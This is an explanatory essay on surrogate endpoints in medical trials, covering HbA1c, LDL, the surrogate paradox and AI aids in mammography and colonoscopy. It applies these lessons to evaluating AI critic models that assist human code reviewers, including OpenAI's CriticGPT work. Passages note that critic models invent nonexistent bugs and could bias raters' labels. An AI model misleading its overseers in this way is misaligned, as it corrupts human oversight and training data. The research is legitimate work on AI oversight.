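People with type 2 diabetes have high blood sugar and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors track their average blood sugar over several months with a test called HbA1c. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* describes the ACCORD trial, which tested an HbA1c target that doctors could reach with various drugs. The trial randomly assigned 10,251 patients to intensive treatment, with a target below 6.0%, or standard treatment, with a target of 7.0% to 7.9%. The intensive group reached 6.4% and the standard group reached 7.5%.

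Over about three and a half years, 257 patients died in the intensive-treatment group and 203 in the standard-treatment group. The death rate was 22% higher with intensive treatment (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths taken together were slightly less common with intensive treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

According to MDedge, neither hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) shortly before death nor any particular drug clearly explained the excess deaths. Severe hypoglycaemia affected 16.2% of the intensive group and 5.1% of the standard group. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that researchers first linked the deaths to these episodes, but later analyses found other predictors of death, including an HbA1c above 8.5% at the start and nerve damage.

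Other trials make it less likely that a low HbA1c is itself deadly. In ADVANCE, with 11,140 patients, the intensive group also reached 6.4%, and 7% fewer of them died than in the comparison group. In VADT, with 1,791 patients, 6.5% more died in the intensive group. Neither difference was statistically significant. The ADVANCE patients began with a lower HbA1c, so their treatment did not have to lower it as much. The way a treatment reaches a target and the patients who receive it may therefore matter as much as the target.

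HbA1c is still a good surrogate for some purposes. Fleming and Powers list it as validated for the damage that diabetes does to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. If doctors had wanted only to prevent blindness, HbA1c might have been a good marker to use in ACCORD. Similarly, a proxy for catching security bugs may be no use to a developer who wants to know whether raters wrongly reject sound programs.

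### Markers that worked

The amount of HIV in the blood, called the viral load, has been much more useful than the CD4 count for judging treatments. In a trial published in 1997, researchers gave 1,156 patients two antiretroviral drugs, with or without indinavir, a third drug that suppresses the virus further. In less than a year, 6% of patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two. Later combinations that kept the virus suppressed let people live with HIV for decades.

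Experts still disagree about how well HIV viral load has been validated as a marker. Fleming and Powers rated large, lasting reductions in viral load as only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and only for some treatments, while the FDA has accepted such reductions as grounds for full approval. Fleming and Powers rated the CD4 count lower, as only a correlate.

Statins are the best example of a treatment that lowers LDL cholesterol and also improves patient outcomes. In a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 people with heart disease, simvastatin lowered LDL by 35%, and deaths over about five years fell from 12% to 8%. In 2010, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. For each 1 mmol/L (about 39 mg/dL) reduction in LDL, major vascular events fell by about 22% and deaths by about 10%.

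Fleming and Powers doubt that researchers often understand a disease and a drug well enough to validate a marker by reasoning about mechanisms alone. Scientists did understand the diseases in which these markers worked. HIV causes AIDS, so a drug that removes the virus acts on the source of nearly all the harm. LDL builds up in artery walls, and people who inherit very high LDL often have heart attacks when young. The case for HDL never had genetic support that strong. But before the trials, HDL and irregular heartbeats also had plausible mechanisms linking them to patient outcomes.

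The successful markers also had evidence from trials that measured patients' outcomes under several treatments. Blood pressure has the most such evidence. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis that drew on studies with about 500,000 people and examined five classes of drug separately, in case one had harmful effects the others lacked. Even with that much evidence, a fall in blood pressure predicted the reduction in strokes very well, in heart attacks less well and in heart failure poorly.

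A third advantage was that the treatments' other effects were small compared with their benefits. Torcetrapib shows how much this matters. It also lowered LDL, with a difference of 22.4 mg/dl (about 0.58 mmol/L) between the two groups. If the relation from the statin trials had held, events would have fallen by about 13%, or somewhat less in so short a trial, but they rose by 25%. LDL was a good surrogate for statins, but not for every drug that lowers it.

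Sometimes the relation between a marker and patient outcomes does hold for a new kind of treatment. Ezetimibe lowers LDL in a different way from statins, and in 2012 Fleming and Powers were concerned about it because early data suggested more cancer deaths among patients who took it with simvastatin. Nobody could have known from the LDL readings how patients would fare, but a later trial of 18,144 patients found no increase in cancer, and cardiovascular events fell from 34.7% to 32.7%, about as much as the statin trials predicted.

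Even when a treatment improves both the marker and the patient's health, the marker may exaggerate the benefit. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome have overestimated health benefits by more than 40%. A developer who sees a large gain in critique quality should probably expect a smaller gain in errors caught, even if the critic model helps.

### The surrogate paradox

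In several of these trials a treatment improved a marker, the marker went with better outcomes, and yet patients did worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox and defined it in terms of average causal effects. The average causal effect of a treatment is the difference between the average outcome if everyone received it and the average if nobody did. With T for treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, and higher values of S and Y being better, the paradox is

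effect of T on S > 0, effect of S on Y > 0, but effect of T on Y < 0.

This definition is stricter than the usual one, which only requires S and Y to be correlated. Chen, Geng and Jia showed that the paradox can occur even with surrogates that meet several formal criteria proposed earlier. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* also describes the reverse, in which a treatment worsens a beneficial marker but helps patients. So even if a tool makes critiques more specific, and specific critiques cause raters to catch more errors, the tool may still not help.

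In 2013 VanderWeele discussed how the paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* reports that he proposed three questions to ask about any surrogate, including whether the treatment might have a harmful direct effect that does not pass through the surrogate. Suppose suppressing irregular heartbeats saves two patients in every hundred, but the drug kills seven in other ways. The marker improves, yet five more patients in every hundred die. This is the usual explanation of CAST. The same arithmetic applies to a critic model that points out two errors but makes raters overlook seven.

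Something else may also cause both a good marker and a good outcome, which statisticians call confounding. If healthier patients naturally have a higher haematocrit, the marker will correlate with survival even if raising it does nothing. Confounding can also hide the harm done by raising a marker. More red cells make blood thicker, so raising haematocrit might itself have injured some patients in the kidney trial, even though the correlation suggested it would help. In oversight, rater skill can be a confounder. Under Chen, Geng and Jia's definition, confounding alone cannot produce the paradox, because the surrogate must itself improve the outcome on average.

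The remaining question is whether the treatment changes the marker in different people from those whom the marker helps. VanderWeele calls this a lack of transitivity. It can produce the paradox even with no confounding and no direct effect, as in this invented example of 100 patients:

| | 60 patients | 40 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Marker without treatment | Bad | Good |
| Marker with treatment | Good | Bad |
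| Heart attack if the marker is good | No | No |
| Heart attack if the marker is bad | No | Yes |

Among 100 patients, treatment raises the number with a good marker from 40 to 60. A good marker is also beneficial on average, since 40 patients would have heart attacks if everyone's marker were bad and none would if everyone's were good. But treatment raises the number of heart attacks from zero to 40, because it improves the marker in the 60 patients for whom the marker makes no difference and worsens it in the 40 who need a good marker to avoid a heart attack.

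The average specificity of a model's critiques could rise while detection fell if the model wrote sharper critiques of programs with obvious bugs, which raters would have rejected anyway, and vaguer critiques of programs with subtle bugs. CAST is harder to explain this way, because the drugs had suppressed irregular beats in every patient who entered the comparison.

### Conditions that rule the paradox out

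*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from work by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. For critic models and specificity, they are:

- Raters catch more errors, or at least no fewer, when critiques are more specific.
- The tool raises the share of critiques above *every* level of specificity, or at least lowers none of these shares.
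- At each level of specificity, raters with the tool catch at least as many errors as raters without it.

Suppose aided raters caught errors at the same rate as unaided raters whose critiques were equally specific. The tool shifts critiques towards greater specificity at every level, and more specific critiques go with more catches, so the detection rate could not fall. Aided raters in fact catch errors at least this often at each level of specificity, so the tool cannot lower the detection rate.

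A rise in average specificity is not enough to meet the second condition. In the three-level example from Buyse and Molenberghs, treatment moved patients from the middle level to both the top and the bottom, so the share above the lowest level fell even though the share at the top rose. An experimenter should therefore compare the full distribution of specificity scores with and without the tool.

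The third condition is the hardest to check, because it requires data on true outcomes from raters who have the tool. It fails in the worked example where the critic model slightly lowered detection, and also in the one where novices learned to write specific critiques and overall detection rose. Meeting all three conditions rules out the paradox, but a tool that doesn't meet them may still improve detection.

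Researchers have kept looking for conditions that are easier to test. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Hsiao and colleagues on how far a new study can differ from earlier ones before the paradox becomes possible. It also cites Ma and colleagues, who calculated limits on the share of individuals whom a treatment could harm while improving their marker. That share can be above zero even when patients benefit on average.

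### Comparing the same people with and without treatment

NEJM Journal Watch reports that, in further analysis of ACCORD, few deaths were attributable to hypoglycaemia and the excess risk was confined to intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7% during treatment. Puzzlingly, then, the people who died were mainly those in whom intensive treatment had failed to lower the marker.

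It would be unfair to compare intensively treated patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% with patients in the standard group who were also above 7%. Most patients on standard treatment were above 7% because their doctors were not aiming any lower. A patient who stays above 7% despite intensive treatment may have more severe diabetes or may not be taking the drugs. Prentice's condition has the same weakness, since it compares treated and untreated people who have the same value of the surrogate.

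Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different comparison in 2002, called principal stratification. As Weir and Taylor explain, each patient has two potential outcomes and two potential marker values, one for each treatment, but researchers see only those under the treatment the patient receives. Frangakis and Rubin group patients by their pair of potential marker values. One group might contain everyone whose HbA1c would stay high under either treatment, and another everyone whose HbA1c would fall only under intensive treatment. The treatment a patient receives cannot change the patient's group, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is fair.

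For ACCORD, the question is how the patients who would not respond to intensive treatment would have fared with standard treatment. In general, a surrogate should meet two requirements. The treatment should improve outcomes for people whose marker it improves, and it should leave outcomes unchanged for people whose marker it doesn't change. Frangakis and Rubin call the second requirement causal necessity. A marker can meet both requirements without being a cause of the outcome, because neither involves changing the marker directly.

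In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens turned this into a measure called the causal effect predictiveness surface. The two horizontal axes show the marker's value with and without treatment, and the surface's height shows the treatment's effect on the outcome. For a useful surrogate, the height is zero wherever the two marker values are equal and rises as the gap between them grows.

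Nobody can observe the same patient's marker both with and without treatment. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how a treatment's effects on the marker and the outcome are related in individual patients. Researchers have to rely on assumptions, such as that they can predict a patient's missing marker value from measurements taken before treatment.

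Experimenters who compare two critic models can sometimes avoid this difficulty. They can have both models critique every program and score each critique for specificity before any rater sees it. They then randomly choose which critique a rater receives and compare detection rates with each critic among programs that have the same pair of scores. If the new critic changes detection where both critiques are equally specific, it must affect raters in some way that specificity does not capture. Experimenters can also see whether the new critic's gains in specificity fall mostly on programs whose errors raters catch with either critique. The method does not work for a proxy such as confidence, which exists only after a rater has read one critique, because that rater cannot then judge the same program afresh with the other.

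## Computer aids for mammography and colonoscopy

A doctor screening for cancer looks for small signs of disease in people who mostly don't have it. Software can mark suspicious places, the doctor decides whether the marks matter, and later diagnoses reveal some of what the doctor missed. A rater who reviews code with a critic model is in much the same position.

Studies of these aids have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse. The first is the aid's accuracy, meaning how often the software marks real cancers and how often it marks healthy tissue. The second is the accuracy of the doctor who uses it. The third is missed disease, meaning cancers that appear later in people the doctor had cleared. An accurate aid can leave both the doctor's accuracy and the amount of missed disease unchanged.

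### How the first aids won approval

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, that might be cancer. The FDA approved one such program, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the early studies supporting this software were done in laboratories and measured how well it marked cancers on selected mammograms.

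The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for a rival product, Second Look, shows how such evidence became a claim about patients. The software marked the cancer on 791 of 930 mammograms that had led to a diagnosis, or 85%. It also marked 62.7% of 177 cancers that radiologists (doctors who read medical images) had missed on earlier mammograms. The company estimated how often radiologists would act on those marks, without testing it, from the share of three expert radiologists who had spotted each cancer without the software. A marked cancer that two of the three had spotted counted as two thirds of a catch. This gave 80.3 catches out of at most 306 visible missed cancers, and the FDA concluded that the software reduced missed cancers by at least 26.2%.

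The FDA considered this a cautious estimate, because a mark might have alerted an expert who had overlooked the cancer. But radiologists in ordinary practice see hundreds of false marks for each real cancer, which could make them more likely to dismiss a correct mark.

A second study did involve radiologists. Ten read 3,946 new mammograms, first without Second Look's marks and then with them. They asked for further tests in 657 cases before seeing the marks and 677 afterwards, so the software added little work. The FDA doesn't report how many of the 20 extra cases were cancers. The design also couldn't show whether the radiologists read less carefully the first time because they knew the software would check after them.

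Computer-aided detection spread quickly in the US after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for it in 2002. Lehman and colleagues report that radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms by 2008. US rules have since become stricter. Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces a regulation that requires makers of such aids to show that the aids improve readers' performance.

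Even a test of readers can mislead if it counts only the cancers they find. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With the aid, the radiologists' detection rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but their false alarm rate also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. In signal detection theory, a single number, d′, measures how well a reader can tell cancers from healthy tissue:

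d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. These figures give a d′ of 0.50 without the aid and 0.51 with it. The calculation is rough because it pools all the readers, but it suggests that the aid mainly made them readier to call women back.

### Results in ordinary practice

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of the aids in everyday use. They followed 222,135 women, who had 429,345 mammograms at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during that time. Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of those mammograms with an aid.

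Medical researchers call the detection rate "sensitivity" and use "specificity" to mean 100% minus the false alarm rate. In both studies, a cancer counted as missed if a doctor diagnosed it within a year of a mammogram that the radiologist had judged normal. The figures for 1998–2002 are from the seven facilities that adopted the aid.

| Measure | 1998–2002, before the aid | 1998–2002, with the aid | 2003–2009, without an aid | 2003–2009, with an aid |
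|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalls for more tests, per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers detected, per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the earlier study, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 of the women screened with the aid had cancer. d′ was 2.15 before the aid and 2.13 with it, so even if the rise was real, the radiologists had again become more suspicious without becoming better at recognising cancer. Fenton's team estimated that the aid led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found.

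After the seven facilities adopted the aid, the share of detected cancers that were ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 28.1% to 37.4%. In this condition, abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and it is much less dangerous than invasive cancer. The software was good at marking the calcium deposits that often accompany it. Similarly, a critic model could help raters find more bugs, but mostly minor ones.

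Fenton's study compared the same facilities before and after they chose to adopt the aid, so something else may have contributed to the extra recalls. A follow-up covering 1.6 million mammograms found a smaller increase, from 8.4% to 8.9%, and no change in sensitivity, according to NEJM Clinician. Lehman's later study found no extra recalls, but still no benefit. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the aid made no difference, so inexperience with the software doesn't explain the result.

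Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with an aid and others without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with the aid and 89.6% without it. Lehman's team advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis and the radiologists may have used the aid on harder cases. A plausible explanation for the lower sensitivity comes from an earlier experiment by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities when the software had left them unmarked. They may have over-relied on the software by taking the absence of a mark as reassurance.

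The low base rate of cancer also makes it hard for such an aid to help. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, the software lets radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but they must act on that one mark while dismissing 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. A critic model that invents bugs would put raters in the same position if few of the programs they reviewed were flawed.

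### A randomised trial of newer AI

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a more recent AI system in a different role. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

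Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection figures in the table come from an earlier analysis, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
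| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. Unlike the early aids, it was associated with higher sensitivity and no increase in false alarms. Better software is one likely reason, but the AI was also used to select which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and the two effects can't be separated in this trial.

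Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or, in this trial, within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did. The difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

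### Why interval cancers are a better measure

Radiologists can detect more cancers without preventing any harm. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding one (overdiagnosis) exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. Others would have been just as treatable at the next screening. An interval cancer, by contrast, has already become apparent in a woman whom screening had cleared. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says interval cancers are typically more aggressive and calls their frequency a central measure of how well a screening test works.

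Sensitivity doesn't solve the problem, because it also counts every cancer found at screening as a success. In MASAI, it is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. If the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women had all been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen from 74% (5.0 ÷ 6.76) to 78% (6.4 ÷ 8.16). Most of the improvement in sensitivity could therefore have occurred without any woman benefiting.

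That is probably too pessimistic about MASAI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit. Still, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Longer follow-up could show how many of the other extra cancers were dangerous ones found early. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

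The AI's accuracy can also improve without any progress on the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had detected, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the share went from 45.0% to 44.5%. A critic model could likewise score better on a benchmark of known bugs while giving raters no more help with the bugs they overlook.

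Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of missed disease. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. Radiologists could see no abnormality in 68.9% of them, even in hindsight. Some of those cancers may have grown after the screening. Many interval cancers would therefore occur even with a perfect reader, and a trial needs very many women to detect an improvement. England launched a trial in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

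### The adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large intestine with a camera and removes polyps, which are growths on its lining. Adenomas are the polyps most likely to turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a proxy for careful inspection, since nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor has missed.

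Patients of doctors with higher detection rates get less cancer later. *The impact of endoscopist performance and patient factors on distal adenoma detection* cites a finding that each additional percentage point is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after a colonoscopy. In its own data, which come from a shorter examination of the lower bowel, patients of doctors with low detection rates later had almost five times as much cancer in that part of the bowel as patients of doctors with high rates. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, cite a 2017 study by Kaminski and colleagues in which a rise in the detection rate over time was associated with fewer later cancers and deaths.

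The detection rate is a crude measure, because a doctor who finds one adenoma and overlooks four gets as much credit as one who finds all five. *Patient- and endoscopist-related risk factors and etiological categorization of post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer* compared ten screening doctors whose detection rates ranged from 44% to 67%. Doctors who found more adenomas per colonoscopy had significantly fewer later cancers among their patients, but the detection rate was not significantly related to later cancers. Ten doctors are too few to show that one measure is better than the other.

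### Whether gains from AI prevent cancer

AI systems for colonoscopy draw a box around possible polyps on the live video. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues in which such a system raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients. If each additional percentage point cut the risk of later cancer by 3%, a gain of 14.4 points would cut it by about a third, but no trial has shown such a reduction.

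The main reason for doubt is that the extra adenomas were mostly small. In Repici's trial, the share of patients with an adenoma of 5 mm or less rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, and the share with one of 6 to 9 mm rose from 5.8% to 10.6%. Small adenomas seldom become cancer. Removing them may prevent a few cancers many years later, but there are also drawbacks. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* warns that patients with more small polyps on record may also need colonoscopies more often.

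Defenders of the AI can point out that the detection rate predicted cancer even though it has always included small adenomas. But that relation across doctors is not a trial-level association. Doctors with high detection rates may also clean the bowel better, look behind more folds and remove polyps more completely, and these habits could prevent cancers whether or not they raise the number of small adenomas found. An AI that draws boxes raises the rate without necessarily changing any of these habits, just as a critic model can make a novice's critiques specific without making the novice an expert. Kaminski's result is more encouraging, but doctors who improved by inspecting more carefully would probably have found a greater number of dangerous growths as well as small ones.

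The gain may also be smaller outside trials. Pedersen and colleagues studied 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. With AI, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among inexperienced doctors. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% without AI and 26.7% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

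*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* points to large ongoing studies, such as ACCEPT, that could show whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths. Until results arrive, the extra adenomas show that AI changes what doctors find, but they do not show how many cancers it prevents.

### Unaided detection after using AI

An aid could also affect the work that doctors do without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI for some of their colonoscopies. The doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. One explanation is that they had come to depend on the AI's boxes and searched less actively when there were none.

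The study's design provides only weak support for this because it compared two periods and did not randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout. If the patients were healthier in the second period, or the doctors were busier, detection could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when the researchers measured their unaided work, so the loss might be temporary. In the Norwegian study, which measured unaided detection after the AI had been removed, detection did not change significantly from the first phase to the last. The share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm fell from 28.3% to 27.2% among experienced doctors and rose from 31.9% to 36.3% among inexperienced ones. The rise almost disappeared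 after adjustment for differences between patients.

This doesn't refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a substantial fall, from 28.3% to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. They had also gained more than a year of practice since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Both studies lacked a group of similar doctors who never used AI, and neither counted later cancers.

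The same question arises when a developer gives raters a critic model and then has them review some outputs alone, either to save money or because the model is unavailable. To answer it, an experimenter would need to assign raters at random to work with or without the critic model for several weeks, then test both groups without it on the same outputs, which would contain errors known only to the experimenter. Comparing aided and unaided raters on a single day cannot answer the question.

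## Critique quality as a proxy

Early mammography aids marked most cancers correctly, yet radiologists found hardly any more cancers with them than without them. A critic model could fail in the same way, because developers usually judge it by the critiques it writes rather than by the verdicts raters reach after reading them.

Five measures of critique quality are easy to confuse: specificity, comprehensiveness, preference, length and inclusion of a known bug. A specific critique names a definite fault in a definite place, and a comprehensive one covers every severe problem. Length is the number of words or separate complaints. A known bug is a particular fault the experimenter already knows about.

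Suppose an experimenter plants a bug in a file-cleaning program, so that it splits folder names at spaces and deletes the wrong files. The table gives scores for four possible critiques.

| Critique | Specific | Comprehensive | Includes the known bug | Invented faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests handling file paths more carefully | No | No | No | 0 |
| Names the line that splits folder names | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
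| Names that line and five faults that don't exist | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Names a line with a security hole that doesn't exist | Yes | No | No | 1 |

If the program also had a severe bug that nobody had planted, the second critique would still include the known bug but would no longer be comprehensive. The table has no column for preference because preference depends on the reader. Someone who knew about the planted bug would probably choose the second critique, but someone who didn't might choose the third because it looks more thorough.

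### How OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used all of these measures except specificity. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. They were supposed to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

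The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor used seven-point scales to rate whether each critique pointed out the inserted bug, missed any severe problem, or contained a nitpick or a fake problem. The contractor also rated how concise each critique was and how good it was overall compared with the other three. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Because CriticGPT was both trained and evaluated on contractors' preferences, its high preference rates are weaker evidence that it helps raters.

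On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural errors, which were bugs in ChatGPT's answers that an earlier rater had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases (a 95% interval would be roughly 58% to 67%). They also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. The two figures are easy to mix up because OpenAI's public summary gives only the second.

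CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both mentioned many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. The researchers thought the main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments. Contractors also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some bugs were very hard to spot.

### Comprehensiveness and invented faults

A critic that makes more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to invent one. Suppose each comment has a 10% chance of naming the known bug and a 50% chance of inventing one. A critique with four comments names the known bug 34% of the time and contains two invented bugs on average. A critique with eight comments names it 57% of the time and contains four invented bugs on average. Throughout their project, McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also tended to catch more real ones.

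The researchers built a search method to control the balance. It generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus to each one's reward model score for every passage of code it comments on, and picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus gives more comprehensive critiques, but with more invented bugs and nitpicks. The researchers did not know which setting would help raters most, and they considered it too expensive to find out by collecting a separate set of training data at each one.

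Having a person edit CriticGPT's critique improved the balance between comprehensiveness and false comments. In human-machine teams, the contractor began with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, often deleted some, and less often added new ones. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks but were no more comprehensive. So the contractors helped mainly by removing false comments, which shows that people can recognise at least some of them. But the experiment measured the finished critique, not whether anyone judged the code more accurately.

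The best balance also depends on who uses the critique. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run the code. They wanted it to make a comment only when the expected benefit was positive:

benefit = p × saving − checking cost − (1 − p) × false alarm cost,

where p is the probability that the comment is correct. If fixing a bug early saves an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes and a false alarm costs ten more, the comment is worth making when p is above 21%. For a minor fault that saves only ten minutes, p must be above 75%. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their reviewer would miss some bugs because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. For automated checks used in training, they preferred to catch as many mistakes as possible. A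 more comprehensive critic could therefore be better for training and worse for developers.

Other researchers combine coverage and correctness in one score. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained models that write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Because there are only two choices, a model can choose correctly with an unreliable critique, and training that rewards only the choice will reinforce that critique. Li's team therefore also scored each critique against a list of key points:

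score = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e),

where m is the number of points that the critique covers correctly, u the number it omits and e the number it misstates. Three correct points, one omission and one misstatement give 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. With this score added to the reward, the models chose the better answer more often on all seven benchmarks. That is good evidence that critique quality matters for a model's own verdicts. As a measure of a critic for human raters, however, the score has a gap, because a fault that the critique invents outside the list costs nothing.

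### Two tests of people's verdicts

McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring the true outcome when they had CriticGPT critique ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

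These verdicts came from people, but the comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from a separate check of answers that it had not selected. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of the answers, including every one that an unaided second rater would have marked down, the unaided rate among the flagged answers would also have been 24%. That case is extreme, but the experimenters could have ruled it out only by showing the flagged answers to other raters without the critiques. They also had no answer key, so some contractors may have lowered a rating because they believed a critique that described a nonexistent fault.

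The other test, the researchers' most direct measurement of raters' accuracy, had known correct answers. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and some of them saw a critique of each solution. The critiques did not help significantly. A stronger critic might have helped, because the researchers had sampled a great many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but generated only one critique per solution, using an early critic that lacked the search method.

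McAleese and colleagues assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to better training data and therefore a better model. The ideal test would be to train one model on labels from aided contractors and another on labels from unaided ones, then compare the two models' code. This was too expensive, so they did not do it. They also noted that the assumption might fail because a critic could remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones into the labels, which could make the trained model worse.

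### Later studies of critics and reviewers

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the kind of experiment that the CriticGPT project mostly lacked. Twenty-nine developers, nearly all working professionals, carried out 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. They worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a ChatGPT review in another third. In the remaining third, they started from a review that correctly listed every planted fault, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

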